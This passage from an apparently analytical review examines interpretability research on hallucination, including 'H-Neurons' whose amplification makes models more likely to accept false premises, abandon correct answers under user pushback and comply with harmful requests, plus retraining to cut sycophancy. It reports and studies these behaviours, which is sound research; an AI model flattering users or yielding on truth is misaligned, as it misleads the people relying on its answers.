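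The best intervention may therefore be to change the training data, even when the network's internal features explain the error. Suppressing the "known answer" features makes Haiku decline the Karpathy question, but on the Jordan question it sometimes produces replies such as "Hypothetical". Developers could instead add fine-tuning examples in which the model declines to give facts it lacks about famous people. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this would work if the examples match what the model doesn't know. Developers could still use the internal explanation to identify which examples to add.

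### Neurons, directions and circuits

Neither of these accounts uses individual neurons, which can be too small a unit to explain a false answer. A direction can combine contributions from many neurons and attention heads. If 1,000 neurons contributed equally to a "known name" direction, switching one off would weaken it by only 0.1 per cent and would probably not change the answer, even if researchers understood exactly what that neuron did.

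For several years, most researchers thought neurons were hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for instance, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so can't give each concept its own neuron. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replaced neurons with learned features.

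Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of press coverage, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

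More systematic studies followed in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a newer Qwen model and found that most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Short written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95 per cent accuracy which of two kinds of passage would activate them, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. They accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

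In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

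Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to describe a neuron. Arora, Wu and colleagues provide further support in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, where they trace circuits directly through neurons and find that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that the two views can be reconciled if networks compress many concepts into the list of numbers that passes between layers, but not into the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise.

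Other results favour larger units. Chen, Cao and colleagues, in *The Knowledge Microscope*, report that learned features affect a model's recall of facts more than neurons do and are easier to interpret. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. An explanation in terms of neurons may therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to understand. *Media Monitor* also reports broader scepticism about Cammarata's essay, which Chris Potts of Stanford considers little more than a hunch.

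Shone and Dunlap report that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This supports using neurons to explain a false answer, but counts against expecting any single neuron to explain it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. If the same is true of false answers, neurons would be more useful for changing them than for detecting them.

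The best unit of analysis may also depend on the question. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down completely into understandable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift towards finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and studying models at several levels of abstraction. A direction may be enough to show that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name. A circuit is needed to show how that led to an answer, and neurons could fill in the steps.

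*Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* examined neurons that seem to specialise in one kind of fact, and found that the choice of internal signal affects which neurons a search identifies. Researchers who link particular neurons to hallucination, as Gao and colleagues do with H-Neurons, therefore need to check whether other methods select the same ones. They also need to show that changing those neurons affects false answers more than changing the same number of random neurons does.

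## What the studies of hallucination neurons found

Gao and colleagues searched six open language models for neurons whose activity predicts false answers. They found that fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict these answers fairly well, and named those neurons H-Neurons. They also argue that H-Neurons make a model over-compliant, meaning it satisfies a request even when doing so compromises truth, safety or integrity. If they are right, the same neurons would help explain why a model invents a medicine's manufacturer, abandons a correct answer when a user objects and complies with a harmful request.

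H-Neurons could predict errors without causing them. They could also cause some errors without being the only neurons that do. Each possibility needs its own evidence.

### Selecting the neurons

To search for these neurons, Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model to each of a set of TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. This removed answers that were wrong only because of random sampling. They then used GPT-4o to mark the tokens that stated the answer, such as a name, so that they could analyse filler like "The answer is" separately.

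A neuron's activation is a poor measure of its influence, because the layer multiplies it by output weights that may be tiny. The researchers therefore measured what each neuron adds to its layer's output:

contribution of neuron *j* at token *t* = ‖*z*ⱼₜ *w*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*ₜ‖

Here *z*ⱼₜ is the neuron's activation, *w*ⱼ is the vector of its output weights, *h*ₜ is the output of the whole layer, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If a neuron adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10, its contribution is 0.02. The contributions in a layer usually add up to more than 1 because neurons can cancel each other out, so they are not exact shares. The measure also ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes towards an answer scores the same as one that pushes equally hard against it.

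They averaged each neuron's contribution over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens, which gave 4,000 sets of measurements from the 2,000 responses. A logistic regression then learned a weight θ for each neuron:

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁*x*₁ + … + θ_D*x*_D))

where *x*ⱼ is the average contribution of neuron *j* and *D* is the number of neurons. Training minimised the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|θ₁| + … + |θ_D|), which sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

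According to the paper's text, the answer tokens of false responses were labelled 1 and everything else 0. The printed formula reverses this for answer tokens, giving 1 to true responses and 0 to false ones, and the second version of the paper still contains the conflict. Anyone who followed the formula would select neurons that are active on true answers. The formula is probably a misprint, since the rest of the method treats 1 as a hallucination.

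Gao and colleagues chose the value of λ that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This was meant to exclude neurons that the model needs for other purposes. But because the researchers selected for a good TriviaQA score after suppression, such a score would not be independent evidence about H-Neurons.

The right and wrong answers also came from different questions. The questions that a model always gets wrong are probably more obscure, so the classifier may have picked out neurons that respond to unfamiliar names or unusual answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would avoid this problem, but the filter removed every question that had both.

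### Predicting false answers

To test the classifiers, Gao and colleagues sampled one new answer per question and kept equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time. They compared each classifier with one that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each cell shows the accuracy with H-Neurons, followed by the accuracy with random neurons.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | BioASQ (biomedical) | Invented entities |
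|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 71.5 / 56.1 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 / 61.1 | 71.3 / 56.8 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 / 62.0 | 70.7 / 59.7 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 68.6 / 58.5 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

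On real questions, H-Neurons did better in all 18 comparisons, by 7 to 20 percentage points. The classifiers were trained only on trivia but also worked on biomedical questions, which shows that the signal is not specific to one dataset. The sets of H-Neurons were also very small, with about 35 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma-3-4B and only about 9 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The results for invented entities are less consistent. A classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's H-Neurons was right 43.1 per cent of the time, worse than both random neurons and guessing, although Gao and colleagues write that H-Neurons did better across all models and settings. The test may also partly explain the high scores in the other models. A truthful reply about a medicine that doesn't exist has to be some kind of refusal or correction, so a classifier could do well just by distinguishing answers from refusals. That might be why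 even random neurons reached 80.9 per cent in Mistral-7B.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a related medical model. Their main measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random false answer above a random true one, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on Gemma's trivia answers reached 0.811 on trivia, 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on Natural Questions.

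Cavus and colleagues conclude that they exceeded the original results on two of the datasets, but they compare their AUROC with the original accuracy, a different measure. Their accuracies, averaged over true and false answers, were 71, 78 and 65 per cent on the three datasets, compared with 77, 71 and 71 per cent in the original. This is still a successful replication, although they counted refusals as wrong answers, so their classifiers may partly have been detecting refusals.

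Classifiers predicted hallucination much less well on kinds of task they had not been trained on. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on trivia, law, finance, school science, moral judgements and flaws in computer code. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563 on the others, with a large drop for all five models. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains.

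Their tasks also differed in format, which could explain much of the drop. The finance task was to label the sentiment of a phrase, and the code task was to say whether a program was vulnerable. A wrong label on either task has little in common with an invented birthday. Transfer was best between law and science, with AUROCs of about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both involve structured reasoning, but both datasets are also multiple-choice.

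Format might also explain their strangest results. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of only 0.210 on moral judgements, so it tended to score right answers as more likely to be wrong than wrong ones. This could happen if a model says "yes" too often on one task and "no" too often on another. Neurons active when it says "yes" would then predict errors on the first task and correct answers on the second, even if they had nothing to do with hallucination.

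The evidence for prediction is therefore good for short factual questions and poor for anything much broader. Even where it works, an accuracy measured on equal numbers of true and false answers can flatter a detector. If a classifier catches 80 per cent of false answers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of true ones, and a tenth of all answers are false, then

share of flagged answers that are false = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 per cent

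so most of its warnings would be about true answers.

### Turning the neurons up and down

To find out whether H-Neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by a factor α between 0 and 3 while the model was writing. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them alone and 3 triples them. Tripling one neuron's activation roughly triples its contribution, because a single neuron barely changes the length of the layer's total output. They then measured four kinds of compliance:

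| Test | What counted as compliance |
|---|---|
| False premises | Answering a question that assumes something false, such as that cats have feathers |
| Misleading context | Adopting false information from the prompt |
| User challenge | Replacing a right answer with a wrong one after the user objected |
| Harmful requests | Giving a response that GPT-4o judged harmful |

Compliance generally rose with α on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.03 for the three smaller models and 2.40 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of α, which seems likely, raising α from 0 to 3 increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

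In some models, compliance with false premises and harmful requests fluctuated or temporarily fell at intermediate values of α. In Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, giving in to a user's challenge became more common and then less common as α increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification pushes a network into states that did not occur in training. This explanation is plausible, but it applies equally to the cases where compliance rose.

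The H-Neurons study doesn't describe a control in which random neurons were scaled, so some of the effect might come simply from disturbing the network. But general damage doesn't fully explain the effect, because it would probably push compliance in the same direction whether the neurons were amplified or weakened. Instead, switching them off generally lowered compliance and amplifying them raised it. The results also count against the idea that H-Neurons only mark unfamiliar names. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened a direction for unknown things, their model declined more questions, whereas amplifying H-Neurons made models more willing to answer.

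The four tests measure hallucination only indirectly. A made-up explanation of cats' feathers is clearly a hallucination. But in the misleading-context test, models were asked to answer from the text provided, so a model that did this, like those that repeated a planted claim about Sydney, was faithful to its source. A model can also comply with a harmful request without saying anything false. None of the tests measured how often a model gives a false answer to a neutral factual question.

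Cavus and colleagues did measure this, using 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. They also switched off the same number of random neurons in the same layers. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

| Model and questions | Normal | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
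| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy in both models, and so did doubling them. If these neurons simply caused false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Cavus and colleagues interpret the falls as confirming that H-Neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test compared the selected neurons only with the normal model. In Gemma, random neurons produced a fall more than half as large. In MedGemma, switching off random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as switching off the selected ones lowered it.

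Lower accuracy could still be consistent with over-compliance. A model that became less willing to guess would lose some correct guesses along with many wrong ones, and this test counted refusals as wrong. The published accuracies don't show whether that happened. The researchers also didn't test general ability, so the drop in accuracy could instead come from damage to the model.

Vaddi and Vaddi found that scaling the selected neurons had no measurable effect on hallucination. They used factors from 0 to 3 in three models, on 200 questions per domain. Switching the neurons off changed the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points and tripling them changed it by 0.06, but neither change was statistically significant. Their contribution score did not divide by the size of the layer's output, so they may have selected different neurons from those in the original study. But two of their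 models, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B, were of the same kinds as models in that study, so differences between models can't easily explain the conflicting results.

A medical study from July 2026 had a similar result. Its probes detected hallucinations in four open models with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86, but changing the neurons most closely linked to hallucination did not reliably control it across 16 combinations of model and dataset.

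Adjusting a direction in a model's internal activity may offer more control than adjusting a few neurons, because a direction specifies how strongly to change every component together. Multiplying a few activations by the same number is much cruder. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, studied text that contradicts or goes beyond a document in the prompt. They had a separate "observer" model read the text and found a single direction in its activity that distinguished unsupported statements from supported ones. Manipulating this direction changed how often a model produced unsupported statements. They traced much of the signal to a small part of the neuron activity in late layers, so a sparse set of neurons and a direction can describe the same signal.

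There is reasonable evidence that H-Neurons influence compliance, although the missing control leaves the size of their effect uncertain. The evidence that they influence ordinary factual errors is weak. Gao and colleagues conclude that simply suppressing or amplifying neurons is not enough for effective control.

### Whether other neurons would do as well

The penalty that makes the classifier sparse also makes its choice of neurons somewhat arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always make identical contributions, and their weights must add up to 1. The penalty is |1| = 1 if one neuron gets all the weight and |0.5| + |0.5| = 1 if they split it equally, so it is the same either way. If their contributions are only nearly identical, and one neuron happens to predict slightly better in the training sample, that neuron may get all the weight and the other none. The classifier would then identify only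 one H-Neuron, even though both neurons are about equally good candidates.

Cavus and colleagues tested for this in Gemma 3 4B. Of the 22 neurons they selected across three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the classifier had left out, so most of the selected neurons had possible substitutes. They don't report how common such close correlates are among other neurons, so this may not be specific to H-Neurons.

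They also repeated the selection on random resamples of the training data and measured how similar the resulting sets were:

similarity = (neurons in both sets) / (neurons in either set)

Two sets of ten neurons that share six would score 6/14, or 0.43. The averages were 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for Natural Questions, so changing the sample replaced a good part of each set. Changing the penalty made a bigger difference. With a penalty on squared weights, splitting a weight of 1 equally between two neurons lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so correlated neurons share the weight. At most a quarter of the original neurons ranked among the most important under this penalty, and for Natural Questions none did.

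The prompt also affects how many neurons are selected. When Vaddi and Vaddi asked models to reason step by step before answering, the number of neurons selected on trivia rose from 71 to 171 in Phi-3.5 but fell from 131 to 55 in Nemotron-Mini-4B.

The selection isn't completely arbitrary, though. In Gemma, the sets for trivia and biomedical questions had four neurons in common, whereas two random sets of that size would almost never share any. No neuron appeared in all three of Gemma's sets, but one in layer 16 appeared in the trivia and biomedical sets and again in MedGemma's biomedical set. It may be useful to study that neuron, or the group of correlated neurons around it.

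The July 2026 medical study is the strongest evidence against a unique site. Selected neurons did better than random ones only when the sets were very small, and a few hundred random neurons recovered nearly all the signal. The original comparison is consistent with this, because its random classifiers used as few neurons as its H-Neuron classifiers.

Some invented numbers show how both results can hold. Suppose each selected neuron separates false answers from true ones by 0.5 standard deviations, each random neuron separates them by 0.075, and the neurons' errors are independent. Combining *n* neurons multiplies the separation by √*n*:

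| Neurons combined | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 9 selected | 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 9 random | 0.075 × √9 = 0.225 | 0.56 |
| 400 random | 0.075 × √400 = 1.5 | 0.86 |

The selected neurons are much better individually, but the signal is spread across the network. Real neurons are correlated, so the numbers would differ, but the same principle applies.

The claim that H-Neurons are the unique site of hallucination therefore fails. Gao and colleagues don't quite make it, but they hypothesise that a sparse subset of neurons drives hallucinations. Their experiments show that a sparse subset is enough to detect many hallucinations. To show that the subset drives them, they would also need to compare its effect with that of the close correlates the classifier left out. Cavus and colleagues propose this comparison but haven't carried it out.

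### Whether the neurons come from pretraining

Gao and colleagues also tested whether H-Neurons exist before a model learns to be an assistant. They applied the classifiers trained on the six assistant models, without retraining, to the corresponding base models. The AUROCs were above chance for every model on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BioASQ, and the two Mistral models exceeded 0.86 on TriviaQA.

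They then measured how much fine-tuning had changed each neuron's weights:

change = 1 − cos(weights before, weights after)

This measure is 0 if a neuron's weights still point in the same direction after fine-tuning. The researchers calculated it for one set of input weights and for the output weights, standardised and averaged the two results, and ranked all the neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed). Random neurons would have an average rank of 0.5. In Mistral-Small, the H-Neurons averaged about 0.97, so fine-tuning had changed them unusually little. The averages in the Gemma and Llama models were above 0.58, which is a statistically significant difference from chance but possibly a small one.

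These results are good evidence that a signal predicting errors exists before fine-tuning, as Ferrando and colleagues' directions did. But they don't prove that the neurons already caused hallucinations in the base models. The most direct test would be to scale the neurons in those models, which the researchers don't describe doing. They also compared the base-model results only with guessing, not with random neurons, which had predicted errors better than chance in the assistant models.

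Stable weights don't prove that a neuron kept the same role. Its activation depends on the outputs of earlier layers, and its effect depends on how later layers use that activation. Fine-tuning could change both without changing the neuron's own weights. The calculation also left out the gate weights, a second set of input weights that help determine how strongly a neuron responds.

Even if the neurons come from pretraining, that doesn't show what produced them. Gao and colleagues attribute them to next-token prediction and cite the theorem on errors from clean data, but the theorem doesn't predict which neurons will be active when a base model errs. The neurons could equally reflect how often a subject appears in the corpus. Examining checkpoints from pretraining could show whether the signal appears as a model learns to recognise familiar names, or only when it begins to give fluent answers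 about unfamiliar ones.

### Retraining the parts linked to sycophancy

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (*A Few Bad Neurons*, 2026) retrained a small part of Google's Gemma 2 models to reduce sycophancy, rather than scaling activations. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as learned features, and trained a classifier to tell sycophantic responses from others. They then mapped the classifier's weights back onto the model's own units, selected about 3 per cent of those units to retrain and froze the rest. For the training examples, they paired prompts in which a user states a false belief with answers that don't go along with it.

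The table shows how often Gemma 2 2B chose the sycophantic answer over a neutral one on three sets of questions. The last row shows the results of a version of Wei and colleagues' training on claims whose truth is unrelated to the user's opinion.

| Training | Language research | Philosophy | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| Selected 3 per cent | 50.0% | 50.2% | 79.6% |
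| Synthetic data | 49.3% | 79.7% | 49.1% |

The method greatly reduced sycophancy on two sets of questions but greatly increased it on the third. The reductions are hard to interpret, because a model whose answers didn't depend on the question could score about 50 per cent on a choice between two answers. After training, the model's position depended less on the user's on Syco-Bench, a separate set of tests, but the model accepted delusional statements slightly more.

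It is also unclear whether the choice of parts mattered. The comparisons did not include retraining a random 3 per cent, so the training examples might have produced the same changes whichever parts were retrained. O'Brien and colleagues call the selected units neurons, but the weights they describe retraining seem to belong to entries in the list of numbers that enters and leaves a feed-forward layer, whereas H-Neurons are units inside the layer. The experiment shows that training a small part of a model can greatly change its sycophancy, but it is weak evidence that particular neurons produce sycophancy.

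### What over-compliance could explain

Gao and colleagues propose over-compliance as a common explanation for several kinds of failure. People who ask a question usually expect an answer, and a model that invents one puts meeting that expectation ahead of telling the truth. The researchers compare this to people who lie to be socially acceptable. The comparison is limited, since a model can tend to answer without any wish to please.

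The idea fits sycophancy best, because agreeing with a mistaken user is over-compliance almost by definition. It also fits guessing, because someone who asks for the retired teacher's birthday expects a date, and "3 July" meets that expectation better than "I don't know". Rewards could strengthen the tendency, whether from a reward model that favours agreeable answers or a program that gives no credit for abstaining. But none of these experiments followed H-Neurons through preference training, so the link to over-optimisation is still a possibility rather than a finding.

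Over-compliance can explain only some of the errors that come from distributional shift. It could explain why a model names a manufacturer for volor pri octacap instead of answering that it has no information about the name. But it can't explain why a model answers that two pounds of feathers weigh the same as a pound of bricks, because the correct answer, that the feathers are heavier, would satisfy the request just as well.

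Over-compliance doesn't explain errors caused by training-data noise. The bushfire models that asserted the arson arrests would have complied equally well by writing an accurate briefing, as the models trained on corrected posts usually did. Over-compliance can help explain why a model answers when it should decline, but not why it has learned a falsehood or lacks a fact.

There is also some evidence that compliance is more than one tendency. Yang, Zehr and colleagues compared training checkpoints from three models. Supervised fine-tuning made these models agree with users' opinions more often but abandon right answers less often, although the base models had received different prompts. A single tendency to comply should have moved both in the same direction.

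The hypothesis may be too broad, because any answer to a question is compliant in some sense. A stricter version would predict that amplifying H-Neurons makes a model attempt more questions without making it less accurate on those it would have attempted anyway. Amplification should then have little effect on multiple-choice questions, because choosing a wrong option is no more compliant than choosing a right one. Vaddi and Vaddi found roughly this, although their average also includes trivia questions, which a model could have declined. Testing the prediction properly would require separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each value of α, but the published scaling experiments report only a single rate.
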